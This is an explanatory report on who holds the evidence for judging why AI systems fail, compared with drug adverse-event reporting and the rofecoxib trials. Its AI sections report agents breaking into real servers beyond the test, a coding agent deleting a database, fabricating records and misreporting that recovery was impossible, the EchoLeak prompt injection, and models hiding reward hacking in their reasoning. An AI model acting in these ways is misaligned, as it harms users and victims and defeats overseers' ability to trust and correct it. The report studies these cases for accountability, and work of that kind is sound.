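# Who Holds the Evidence When AI Systems Fail, Compared with Drug Safety and Climate Attribution

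## What it takes to say why an AI system failed

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system does harm or breaks its instructions, the company that built it usually holds the evidence about the cause. In drug safety and climate science, the evidence is spread more widely. A drug's maker runs most of the trials and holds the results, but doctors see the patients, and regulators and university researchers can look for the same harm in health records that the maker does not own. Scientists studying whether greenhouse gases made a heatwave more likely work mostly from public weather observations and from climate models run by research institutes, and no oil company can withhold either. An AI developer typically holds the weights (the numbers learned in training that make up a model), the logs of what the system did, and the training data. Some developers publish their weights, but they rarely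 publish the logs or training data. Outsiders see whatever the developer releases and any damage that reaches them.

Attribution is a reasoned judgement of what caused a particular failure, and to what extent. The usual test is counterfactual, which means asking what would have happened without the suspected cause. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea in 1973, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes the theory and the problems it met in the following decades. Anglo-American courts use a cruder version, the "but-for" test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes as asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. Investigators can ask the same question about an AI failure, but it is hard to answer because nobody can observe the run that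 did not take place.

### The rival explanations

Suppose a developer gives a hacking exercise to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a browser or a command line, and the agent breaks into a real company's server. The cause may be misalignment, meaning that the agent pursued an aim or used a means that its developer or user did not intend, for reasons that lie in the trained model. It may be misconfiguration, an error in how people set up the system or the test, such as a network connection left open by mistake. It may be misuse, where someone asked for the break-in outright or planted hidden instructions in a page that the agent read (a "prompt injection"). Or the task itself may have been at fault, for example because the instructions described every machine within reach as part of the exercise, or because the scoring gave full marks for a stolen answer.

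Official schemes make only some of these distinctions. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), separates malicious use from malfunctions, which include both unreliability and loss of control. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, says that three US government agencies published voluntary guidance on 16 October 2026 that defines a "control incident". The term covers significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight, when no operator or adversary directed them. This definition excludes misuse but doesn't distinguish a misaligned model from a badly written task.

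What looks like misalignment may also have other explanations within the model. The checklist in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) asks researchers who claim to have found something like deception to list two to five other explanations for it. The model may have followed an instruction, played a role, got confused, or met inputs unlike those in its training. It may also just be inconsistent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits models' errors into a part that is consistent across attempts and a part that varies randomly. The random share grew the longer the models reasoned and acted, and the paper predicts failures that look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Four of its five authors list an affiliation with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, or with Anthropic's fellows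 programme. This doesn't discredit the finding, but it makes independent replication more important.

Researchers disagree about what counts as "misalignment". *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) counts a system as misaligned when its traits differ from those workers would prefer, for example when it was imaginative and they wanted it practical. This definition can include a system that is too imaginative because someone configured it badly. The study used a prompt, supplied with incident descriptions and news reports, to assess whether the system showed the unwanted trait and whether the incident would still have occurred without it. It found misalignment behind 378 task occurrences in 179 incidents. The counterfactual test is the right one, but news reports seldom contain much evidence of what would have happened otherwise.

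### Two causes, both necessary

These explanations are compatible. In the example, someone had left open a connection to the server, and the model went ahead when it found the connection. Both factors pass the but-for test, because the agent would not have broken in if the connection had been closed or if it had run on a model that stops at a real company's login page.

*The causal pie model* (Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch, 2014) borrows an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, in which a lamp needs a bulb, wiring, a closed switch, a grid and a power source to shine. Removing any one of them puts out the lamp, so each accounts for 100% of the light and the causes add up to 500%. On this view, it makes no sense to say that a break-in was 70% misconfiguration and 30% misalignment. *Probabilities of causation of climate changes* (2017) distinguishes necessary causes from sufficient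 ones. An event can't happen without its necessary causes, though it may require other things too, while a sufficient cause is enough to bring the event about. In the break-in example, the open connection and the model's readiness to use it were each necessary, but neither was sufficient.

A developer that names the misconfiguration as "the" cause has therefore picked one of two true counterfactuals. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. The theft made her ill compared with leaving the shop empty-handed, but not compared with paying for the cake. Likewise, the break-in happened because the connection was open rather than closed, and because the model carried on rather than stopping. An incident report can be accurate and still include only one of these comparisons.

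When several factors contribute to a failure, people tend to blame the one that departs from what they expected. If a gardener and the Queen both fail to water someone's flowers, most people blame the gardener, although either could have saved the plants. If an AI system attacks a stranger's server, a security engineer who expects any model to attack whatever it can reach will blame the open connection, while a customer who expects it not to will blame the model.

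The answer can also depend on which cases are available to compare. Wensink and colleagues give the example of phenylketonuria, a metabolic disease that requires both a mutated gene and an amino acid in the diet. Everyone eats the amino acid, so genes explain all the variation in who falls ill. If everyone had the mutation and only some people ate the amino acid, diet would explain all of it. Similarly, if a developer runs one model through thousands of tests, a few of them with an open connection, its logs will show break-ins only where the connection was open, and the set-up will seem to be the full explanation. An outside tester who puts ten different models into the same open environment will find that the break-ins vary with the model.

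Real incidents can involve more than one failure. According to a summary on the Japanese site TechFeed, a set-up error left a path to the internet open during tests of Anthropic's models in 2026, and one model carried on even after it had worked out that its target was probably real. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026), a student essay, recounts how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted 1,206 executives' records from an entrepreneur's database, although he had written his key constraints in capital letters. Huang blames the way such systems grant permission, which is to check single operations but not whether the whole sequence is what the user meant to authorise. Tighter permissions might well have saved the records. But the agent also made up four thousand user records and wrongly told the entrepreneur that he could not recover his data.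 Permissions do not explain that false answer, so an investigator has to ask about it and the deletion separately, since they may not share all their causes.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Outputs, such as a deleted file, a message to the user or entries in the victim's server log, show what happened. People outside the company often have some of them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) illustrates the limits of this evidence with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public advisories show that an attacker's text got past the filters, but not whether the model failed to distinguish that text from its user's requests, which would be confusion, or distinguished it and complied anyway, which would be closer to misalignment.

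Outsiders who can query a system learn more. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least this "black-box" access because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited. Repeated queries can show that a behaviour recurs and under which prompts, but they reveal little about how training produced it.

A transcript is the record of one run of an AI system. It lists the system's actions in order and, where the developer keeps the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, the stated reasons for them. A transcript can also help in a case where the but-for test is known to fail. If an agent had two open routes to the internet and used one, closing that one might have changed nothing, since the agent could have taken the other. An investigator can learn which route the agent used only from a record of the steps. Ezell and colleagues rate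 reasoning traces as informative about all the groups of causes in their framework: how people built and trained the system, the circumstances it met, and the errors it made in handling them. They rate user prompts as informative only about the circumstances.

However, Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that a model's reasoning text does not always match the process behind its output. They also cite experiments on reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route that the designers did not intend. Models penalised for reasoning about reward hacking could learn to hide it, so a transcript with no sign of it may only reflect how the developer trained the model to write. Transcripts also expire. As of 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer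 of ChatGPT, offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default.

An investigator who has the model's weights can run it again and change one thing at a time: close the connection, reword the instruction, or remove the hint that this is a test. Medicine lacks this advantage because the same patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. A model's behavior varies from run to run, so the investigator compares how often the failure occurs under each condition. This fits Lewis's theory, under which something is a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without it. Repeated runs also distinguish consistent pursuit of a wrong aim from the random variation that Hägele and colleagues measured. Studying rare failures takes a great many runs, and the investigator needs the same model version, surrounding software and settings as in the incident.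 *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds that access to a model's inner workings lets auditors interpret the model more thoroughly and train it further to test what it can do.

Reruns may establish that a model seeks out open connections without explaining how it came to do so. To explain that, an investigator needs the training data and the reward records, which show what training reinforced. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, has proposed letting independent researchers search training data for earlier episodes of the same kind, interview staff and run the models themselves. For the deepest inquiries, METR suggests ablations, in which someone removes part of the training data and studies how the model's behaviour changes.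 It concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

None of this settles whether a person made a mistake in the set-up. The weights don't record who left a connection open or whether they meant to. That evidence comes from configuration files, change logs and the people who ran the test, and these too are usually inside the company.

### Five questions to ask of every case

The right method is less useful to investigators who cannot get the records. "Custody of evidence" means who holds the records needed to judge a cause, and who decides on access to them. The same five questions help establish custody for a drug, a heatwave or an AI system.

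1. Who noticed the failure? Harm to people outside a company can surface without the company's consent, and a doctor can report an illness after a drug without first proving that the drug caused it. A failure inside a private test may have no outside witness at all.
2. Who kept the record, and for how long? An inquiry that starts after the logs have expired has to rely on outputs and memory.
3. Who set the scope? The outside investigators of the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, received about 1,300 transcripts under an agreement that left the effectiveness of safeguards out of scope, as Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, states.
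4. Who named the cause? Developers know their systems best, but Ezell and colleagues point out that they have poor incentives to share some of what they find.
5. Who can redo the analysis? A conclusion that only its author can check rests on trust in the author, however careful the work was.

### How publication changes the count

Even if every published attribution were correct, the published cases could mislead about how common each cause is. Suppose misalignment caused 50 of 100 failures and set-up errors caused the other 50, and developers published 40% of the misalignment cases and 80% of the set-up errors. The public would see 20 misalignment cases and 40 set-up errors, and would conclude that misalignment causes a third of failures, when the true share is half. With the publication rates reversed, misalignment would seem to cause two thirds.

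If misalignment causes a share *m* of failures, and developers publish a fraction *a* of those failures and a fraction *b* of the rest, then misalignment's share of published failures is *ma* / (*ma* + (1 − *m*)*b*). For a given *m*, this share depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. If developers published 10% of each kind, most failures would stay hidden, but misalignment's share of the published ones would still match *m*, apart from chance.

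Published incidents could understate or overstate the share of failures caused by misalignment. A misaligned model embarrasses its maker more than a wrong network setting does, and labeling an incident as misalignment can directly affect whether it is disclosed. *Der von OpenAI nicht offengelegte Vorfall mit Agenten ist ein Zugangsproblem*, a vendor's comment in German in Global Security Mag, claims that OpenAI first classed one incident as misalignment rather than as a security incident, and that it therefore came to light only when researchers published their findings. This is weak evidence because the vendor sells access controls. On the other hand, researchers look for misalignment and publish the cases they find. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Because that collection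 includes only such incidents, it cannot show what share of all failures misalignment causes. Public incident databases are also selective, because they depend on news articles and voluntary reports.

The example has so far given each failure a single cause. Suppose instead that 20 of the 50 set-up errors did damage only because a misaligned model exploited them. Misalignment then played a part in 70 of the 100 failures. If the original publication rates hold and the 20 mixed cases are as likely to be published as the other set-up errors, 36 of the 60 published failures involve misalignment, but only 20 are labelled that way. Wensink and colleagues recommend sorting outcomes by whether a given factor played a part, which would identify all 36. But estimating the full 70 requires the publication rates, which an outsider cannot calculate without knowing how many incidents the developers left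 unpublished.

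## Drug adverse-event reports and who judges their cause

Drug regulators also work from the cases reported to them, and most cases are never reported. US law partly addresses this by requiring manufacturers to report serious harm before anyone has established the cause, so a company usually cannot keep an event from the regulator by deciding that its drug did not cause it. The rule has an important exception, though, and manufacturers shape much of the evidence that regulators judge.

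Two disasters led to these duties. In 1937 a liquid medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed 107 people in the United States, and a 1938 Act then required manufacturers to show that a medicine was safe before selling it, according to *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries*. Around 1960 thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. Doctors in Germany and Australia raised the alarm. In 1962 Congress amended the Act to require manufacturers to prove that a drug worked, keep records of how patients fared on it after approval, and report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

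### From the patient to the regulator

Suppose a woman starts a new arthritis drug and two months later is in hospital because part of her liver has died. The drug's label mentions only raised liver enzymes. Her husband phones the manufacturer, where staff check whether they have an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, an adverse reaction and a suspect product. *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance* (2022), by Ball and Dal Pan of the FDA, explains that the company must prepare a report if it has all four. Nobody has to show that the drug caused the liver damage before the company reports it.

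The US rule for marketed drugs, 21 CFR 314.80 (eCFR, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*), defines an adverse event as any event associated with the use of the drug, "whether or not considered drug related". If the event is both serious and unexpected, the company must report it within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information. Serious events include death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the current label does not list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer version. In an example very close to the woman's case, the regulation counts death of liver tissue as unexpected when the label refers only to elevated enzymes or hepatitis.

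The company must then investigate, and it has another 15 days to report anything new it learns. If it cannot get more information, it must keep a record of its attempts. Less urgent events go into periodic reports, which are quarterly for the first three years after approval and annual after that. The company must keep records of every adverse event it knows of, including raw data and letters, for 10 years. If it fails to keep these records or make the reports, the FDA may withdraw approval, which ends sales of the drug. A report is not an admission that the drug caused harm, and the company may still deny that it did.

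The exception is for events in studies conducted after approval, for which the company must send the FDA a 15-day report only if it "concludes that there is a reasonable possibility" that the drug was the cause. The periodic reports also leave out events from these studies, except for the 15-day cases. So if the woman had fallen ill in the manufacturer's own trial, the manufacturer's opinion about the cause would have decided whether this rule required a report at all.

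Her doctor, or any patient, can also report directly to the FDA through its MedWatch programme instead of going through the company. Reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients in the United States. If her doctor and her husband both report her liver failure, the FDA may end up with two records of it.

The European Union has a similar arrangement. According to *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions*, doctors in Germany report to their professional body's drug commission or to a federal authority, companies must run their own monitoring systems, and all the cases go into EudraVigilance, the database of the European Medicines Agency (EMA). In *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026), the EMA asks people to report even when it is unclear whether the medicine was responsible. EudraVigilance received more than 1.7 million reports in 2024, 63%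 of them from outside the European Economic Area, according to *医薬品安全性情報* (2025), a bulletin of Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences.

For more than a decade, the FDA kept drug reports in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). On 11 March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which it describes as a single replacement for seven databases that together took in about 6 million reports a year on drugs, vaccines, devices, foods and other products. The agency presented publication in real time, rather than quarterly, as one of the gains. This was a smaller change for drugs, because FAERS data had already moved to daily publication, as Ophthalmology Management reported in *FDA Begins Real-Time Reporting of Adverse Event Data*. The launch also did not change what companies have to submit, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Adverse Events Centralized*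 (2026). *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring System* (Lakhan, 2026) counted 32.8 million reports on the public dashboard on launch day.

### Judging one case

The report form has one field for whether the event abated after the patient stopped the drug or reduced the dose (dechallenge), and another for whether it came back when the patient took the drug again (rechallenge). These tests are as close as medicine gets to rerunning a single case without the suspected cause. Dechallenge is the weaker test because many illnesses pass by themselves. A reaction that returns on rechallenge is much harder to attribute to something else, but few doctors would give a drug back to a patient whose liver had just failed, so rechallenge evidence is usually missing for the most serious harms.

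Assessors have two well-known tools for judging from such facts whether a drug caused an event. One is the set of WHO-UMC categories used by the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs the World Health Organization's international drug monitoring. A case is "certain" if the timing fits, no disease or other drug can explain the event, the patient's recovery after stopping the drug is plausible, the event is a recognised, well-defined effect of such a drug, and, where necessary, restarting the drug confirms the link. It is "probable" if the timing and recovery fit and other explanations are unlikely; no restart is needed. It is only "possible" if another disease or drug could equally explain the event. Further categories cover unlikely cases and those with too little information to judge.

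The other tool is the Naranjo scale of 1981, which scores ten questions. The woman gets 2 points because her illness began after she took the drug, 1 because she improved after stopping, 2 if her doctors find no other cause, and 1 because blood tests confirmed the damage. Her total is 6, and 5 to 8 means "probable". If she had also been drinking heavily, she would lose 1 point for having another possible cause instead of gaining 2, and her total of 3 would mean "possible". A relapse on restarting the drug would add 2 to her original score and bring it to 8, one short of "definite". The scale also adds a point for earlier conclusive reports of the same reaction, so the first patients to suffer a new side effect cannot get that point.

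Fixed scores make an assessor's reasoning visible, but someone still has to decide whether the drinking was heavy enough to count as another cause. Companies and the FDA both assess cases, and according to Ball and Dal Pan they rely mainly on expert judgement and "global introspection", in which an expert weighs everything in the file and forms an overall view. One test in their review compared a program's verdicts on causation with those of safety staff at the drug company Roche. The program scored 0.71 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, and Ball and Dal Pan conclude that such tools still need a human check. The test used the Roche staff's verdicts as the standard, so it could not measure how often the staff were right.

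The FDA uses similar language in its verdicts. KFF Health News' September 2026 investigation *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* reports that the agency had identified dozens of cases of liver damage "possibly" or "probably causally associated" with Tavneos, a treatment for a set of rare autoimmune diseases.

### Judging many cases

One probable case is seldom enough to establish that a drug causes an event, so regulators also look for a signal, a pattern in the reports that suggests a possible cause and warrants investigation. The simplest calculation is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of a drug's reports that concern a given event with the same share for all other drugs.

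Suppose the database holds 1,000 reports about the arthritis drug, 30 of them of liver failure, and 100,000 reports about other drugs, 500 of them of liver failure. Liver failure then makes up 30 / 1,000 = 3% of the reports for the arthritis drug and 500 / 100,000 = 0.5% of the reports for the others, a ratio of 6. Under a common rule of thumb, a signal requires a ratio of at least 2 and at least three cases, so this would be a strong signal.

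Such a ratio would not prove that the drug damages livers, because the patients may have a disease that does so, or doctors may often prescribe the drug with another one that does. Publicity can also raise the ratio. If news coverage prompts 30 families to report old cases, the drug now has 60 liver reports out of 1,030, and the ratio rises to almost 12 without a single new illness. Reports of other problems can lower it. If 1,000 people instead report mild headaches, the drug has 30 liver reports out of 2,000, and the ratio falls to 3. This is a concern in Europe, where EudraVigilance seems to have grown mainly through non-serious reports from the public, according to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*.

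The ratio also doesn't give the risk to a patient, because the database has no count of users. Thirty liver failures would be 3 in 1,000 among 10,000 users but 3 in 100,000 among a million, and the reports would look identical. The FDA warns on its public dashboard that nobody can use the data to estimate how often an event occurs, and that the agency has not verified the reports. Lakhan found that Humira, an arthritis drug, had the most reports of any product, 662,612, but a drug can have many reports simply because many people have taken it for years.

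### The reports that never arrive

The standard figure for unreported adverse reactions still comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), which reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies looked intensively for adverse reactions in hospitals or general practices, then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Even in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

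In the example, if 94% of cases went unreported, the 30 reports would represent 500 cases of liver failure. They would represent about 167 cases if 82% went unreported, and 1,500 if 98% did. A real drug's count can't be reliably corrected this way because the reporting rate for that drug is unknown, but the range shows how poorly a raw count measures the number of cases. Newer work has not replaced the 94% figure. The German study, published in 2026, still describes the extent of under-reporting as unknown and uses a 2006 estimate that only 5% to 10% of reactions are reported.

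As with unpublished AI incidents, missing reports distort the ratio only when reporting is uneven. If doctors were twice as likely to report liver failure after a new drug as after the old ones, equal reporting would have given a ratio of only about 3.

In *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) reviewed 65 studies of why health professionals don't report. The most frequent reasons were not knowing what to report or how (86% of studies) and lack of time or interest (85%). In 45% of studies, some professionals feared looking foolish over a mere suspicion, or reported only when they were sure of the drug's role, and in 34% some thought it nearly impossible to be sure. Legal fears appeared in 29%. Within a typical study, only a minority of respondents gave any one reason. Still, many professionals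 apply a test of causation that the reporting systems deliberately leave out. A legal duty to report doesn't solve underreporting on its own. German doctors have a professional obligation to report, but in one survey only 43% of general practitioners knew about it.

### How much passes through the manufacturer

Most adverse-event reports start with consumers but reach the regulator through companies. *Population-scale identification of differential adverse events before and during a pandemic* found that consumers first made 55% of about 3.7 million FAERS reports, physicians 16% and lawyers 3%. But people often tell the manufacturer rather than the regulator. According to Ball and Dal Pan, FAERS receives nearly two million reports a year from industry and several hundred thousand directly from the public. Outsiders may now find it harder to separate these two sources because, according to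 Lakhan, the AEMS dashboard counts manufacturers' submissions under "healthcare professional".

The route a report takes affects what the regulator can learn. Dedefo, Kassie and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions*, checked 17,897 reports on three classes of diabetes drugs for basic facts such as age, sex and how the patient took the drug. In Canada, reports that came straight from consumers or health professionals contained 82% of these facts on average, and company reports contained 57%. In the UK, the figures were 80% to 82% for direct reports and 69% for company reports. An earlier Spanish study that they cite found enough information to judge the cause in 55% of health professionals' reports but only 23% of companies'. These figures don't show that companies remove details, because, as Dedefo and colleagues point out,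 the person who first contacted the company may never have supplied them. An assessor who doesn't know the dose or the outcome can make little use of either scale.

Companies also run many of the studies meant to follow up safety concerns. The FDA approved Tavneos in 2021 after its own experts objected that the safety data were limited, and it ordered the manufacturer to run another safety study, partly to look at liver damage. By autumn 2025 the study had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients. KFF Health News found almost 600 such studies behind schedule in a federal database, about a third of those under way. A government spokesperson replied that delays can have legitimate reasons and do not show that a product has an unresolved safety problem. Even when a delay is legitimate, the company can keep selling the drug while patients and doctors wait for an answer that only the company has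 been ordered to produce.

### What the manufacturer does not control

The FDA has some power to check the company's records. Its inspectors can visit a manufacturer, examine how staff classified complaints as serious or unexpected, and copy the written procedures if they find serious deficiencies. Doctors and patients also report directly to the agency, which gives it cases that no company has filtered. The FDA explains that its staff also screen the whole database and post potential signals every quarter, so the agency can flag a pattern even if a manufacturer sees none in its own cases.

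Because the reports are published, others can repeat part of this work. A university researcher can download them, recalculate the ratio for the arthritis drug and publish a different conclusion without asking the manufacturer. Rejudging the woman's case is harder because the FDA, for good reason, withholds the names of patients, doctors and hospitals, so an outsider cannot phone her doctor to ask about the drinking.

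The missing count of users has to come from another source. One in the United States is Sentinel, which American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Issues FY24 Drug Safety Priorities Report* names alongside FAERS as a core part of the FDA's drug safety work. Sentinel draws on insurance claims and other health records, which insurers and health systems keep on their own computers in a shared format. The FDA decides what to ask and sends them a query, and they run it and return summary results. The organisations that hold the data have no stake in the particular drug's approval.

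Sentinel can compare rates. If 40 of 20,000 people on the arthritis drug were hospitalized with liver failure within a year, and 20 of 20,000 similar people on an older drug were, the rates are 0.2% and 0.1%, so the new drug's users had twice the risk. Those cases count even if no doctor suspected the drug. But the patients weren't randomly assigned to the drugs, and doctors may have given the new one to people who were already sicker. Analysts can adjust for recorded differences, such as earlier diagnoses, but not for unrecorded ones, which often include drinking. Insurance records also contain little data on a new drug while it has few users. In that period, the best comparison between patients who took the drug and patients who did not is often a trial that the manufacturer ran, as it was for the painkiller rofecoxib.

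## Rofecoxib and rosiglitazone, where the makers held the decisive data

Merck launched the painkiller rofecoxib in 1999 as Vioxx. Older drugs of the same family, such as ibuprofen and naproxen, block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation, while blocking COX-1 makes blood platelets less likely to clump but leaves the stomach prone to ulcers and bleeding. Rofecoxib mainly blocks COX-2, and Merck sponsored a large trial called VIGOR to find out whether this made it safer for the stomach. More patients had heart attacks on rofecoxib than on naproxen, and Merck held most of the evidence about why.

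### Two explanations for one result

*Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, by Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, reported the VIGOR results in the New England Journal of Medicine in November 2000. Doctors at 301 centres had randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to a standard dose of naproxen or to 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use. Half the patients were followed for at least nine months. A steering committee oversaw the analysis and the drafting of the paper, and only two of its 14 members worked for Merck.

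Rofecoxib harmed the stomach less than naproxen did, as Merck had hoped. Ulcers, bleeds and similar events occurred at a rate of 2.1 per 100 patient-years with rofecoxib and 4.5 with naproxen, a relative risk of 0.5 (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 0.6). The interval gives the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, and if it includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

However, more patients had heart attacks on rofecoxib (0.4%) than on naproxen (0.1%). The paper presented this as a reduction by naproxen, giving a relative risk of 0.2 (0.1 to 0.7). The arithmetic is correct, but it treats the rate on rofecoxib as the baseline. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show how many heart attacks the same patients would have had on neither drug. Rofecoxib might have caused the extra heart attacks, naproxen might have prevented some, or both. As with the AI agent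 that broke in through an open connection, the facts were consistent with both an account that blamed the company's product and one that did not.

According to the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, Merck argued before an FDA advisory committee in February 2001 that naproxen's protective effect fully explained the difference in heart attacks between the two drugs. In the complete data, 20 patients on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen had heart attacks over almost equal periods of observation. If rofecoxib had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented 16 of 20 heart attacks, or 80%. The FDA's medical reviewer could not rule out some protection, but he found several lines of evidence against it as the only explanation. The newsletter reported that no study had shown that naproxen prevents heart attacks, and that naproxen's effect on platelets wears off quickly, whereas aspirin's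 is irreversible.

VIGOR had no placebo group, so Mukherjee and colleagues (2001) compared its heart-attack rate with the rate among people on placebo in four trials of aspirin. The rofecoxib patients had 20 heart attacks in 2,698 patient-years, or 0.74% a year, compared with about 0.52% in the placebo groups. But VIGOR's patients had rheumatoid arthritis, which itself raises the risk of heart disease, so this comparison also could not establish whether rofecoxib was responsible. Merck and the FDA negotiated at length before the VIGOR results were added to the drug's label in April 2002, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet.

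### Three heart attacks left out of the paper

The VIGOR paper reported the percentages of patients who had heart attacks but not the numbers, and it left out three heart attacks, all in patients on rofecoxib. The journal's editors published the figures with and without those three in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005).

| Patients | Heart attacks without the three (rofecoxib / naproxen) | Relative risk (95% interval) | Heart attacks with the three | Relative risk (95% interval) |
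|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 / 4 | 4.25 (1.39–17.37) | 20 / 4 | 5.00 (1.68–20.13) |
| Aspirin indicated | 8 / 0 | infinite (1.65 upwards) | 8 / 0 | infinite (1.66 upwards) |
| Aspirin not indicated | 9 / 4 | 2.25 (0.63–10.02) | 12 / 4 | 3.00 (0.91–12.78) |

The omission barely changed the overall result. The paper treated naproxen as the protective drug, and its relative risk rounds to 0.2 whether calculated as 4/17 or 4/20. The omission did more to support a second claim, that rofecoxib's excess of heart attacks was concentrated in a small group of patients who should have been taking aspirin. VIGOR had excluded people who were taking aspirin, but 4% of its patients had a history of heart trouble or stroke that called for it. The paper reported that these patients accounted for 38% of the heart attacks and that the difference between the drugs was not significant among the rest. A doctor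 could conclude that rofecoxib was safe for anyone who did not need aspirin. With the three omitted heart attacks included, the relative risk among patients who did not need aspirin was 3, although the interval still just included 1. Curfman and colleagues called the contrast between the two groups misleading.

The editors had known about the three heart attacks since 2001 but had assumed they happened too late to include in the paper. Then lawyers for people suing Merck subpoenaed a memo dated 5 July 2000. It indicated that at least two of the authors had known of the heart attacks four and a half months before publication, while they could still revise the manuscript. Curfman and colleagues also found from a computer diskette that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before its first submission.

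According to CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, Merck replied that the three heart attacks had occurred after a cut-off date fixed in advance. Fixing the date in advance normally keeps a sponsor from stopping the count at a convenient moment, but the editors responded in 2006 that the cut-off for heart events fell a month before the one for stomach events, and that the paper had not disclosed this. Bombardier and ten other authors from outside Merck maintained that they had followed the rules and that their conclusions stood.

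According to a timeline in CMAJ, Merck did send the FDA data that included the three heart attacks in August 2000, and the FDA posted a review showing all 20 in February 2001, eleven weeks after the paper came out. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a 2002 analysis in which outside researchers added unpublished VIGOR data from FDA reports and found a statistically significant increase in serious clots and related events. The duty to report to the FDA therefore kept the heart attacks on record, but it did not correct the paper that doctors were reading.

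### The trial that ended the argument

The placebo comparison came from APPROVe, a trial in which Merck tested whether three years of rofecoxib would prevent new growths in the bowels of people who had already had one removed. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports the heart results. The trial randomly assigned 1,287 patients to 25 mg of rofecoxib a day and 1,299 to a placebo. The doctors running it reported serious clotting events, such as heart attacks and strokes, in 121 patients. Outside committees that did not know who was taking which pill confirmed 72 of these cases, 46 on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. Adjusted for time under observation, the relative risk was 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11). Because the control group took a placebo, naproxen couldn't explain the difference.

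An external safety board and the steering committee recommended stopping the trial about two months early. Merck took rofecoxib off the market on 30 September 2004, the day the trial ended (Nissen, 2006, *ADAPT*). The company had funded the trial and held its data, and five of the paper's twelve authors were Merck employees. But the outside investigators had full access to the data, and a statistician who knew which patients were on the drug gave safety data to the external board. Without that arrangement, Merck alone would have decided when the evidence was strong enough to act on.

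Bresalier and colleagues also concluded that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months, which mattered to anyone who had taken rofecoxib for only a few months. In the first 18 months there were 22 events on rofecoxib and 20 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.18 (0.64 to 2.15). Afterwards there were 24 and 6, a relative risk of 4.45 (1.77 to 13.32). But the confidence interval for the first 18 months reaches above 2, so the early data did not rule out a doubling of risk. Bresalier and colleagues withdrew the statement in 2006. They had reported the result of a different statistical test from the one they described, and the test they described gave a weaker result.

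### How early the risk was visible

After the withdrawal, Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, examined when the evidence had become strong enough to show the risk. They used a cumulative meta-analysis, which adds trials in date order and recalculates the pooled result each time. According to rheuma-online's *Hinterher ist man immer klüger*, the trials up to the end of 2000 covered 20,742 patients and 52 heart attacks, and the relative risk was 2.30 (confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). On this calculation, the risk was visible almost four years before the withdrawal.

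Jüni and colleagues also pooled observational studies of naproxen and found only a small protective effect, a relative risk of 0.86 (0.75 to 0.99). If rofecoxib were harmless, protection of that size would produce a ratio of about 1.16 (1 / 0.86) between the two groups in VIGOR, but the actual ratio was 5.

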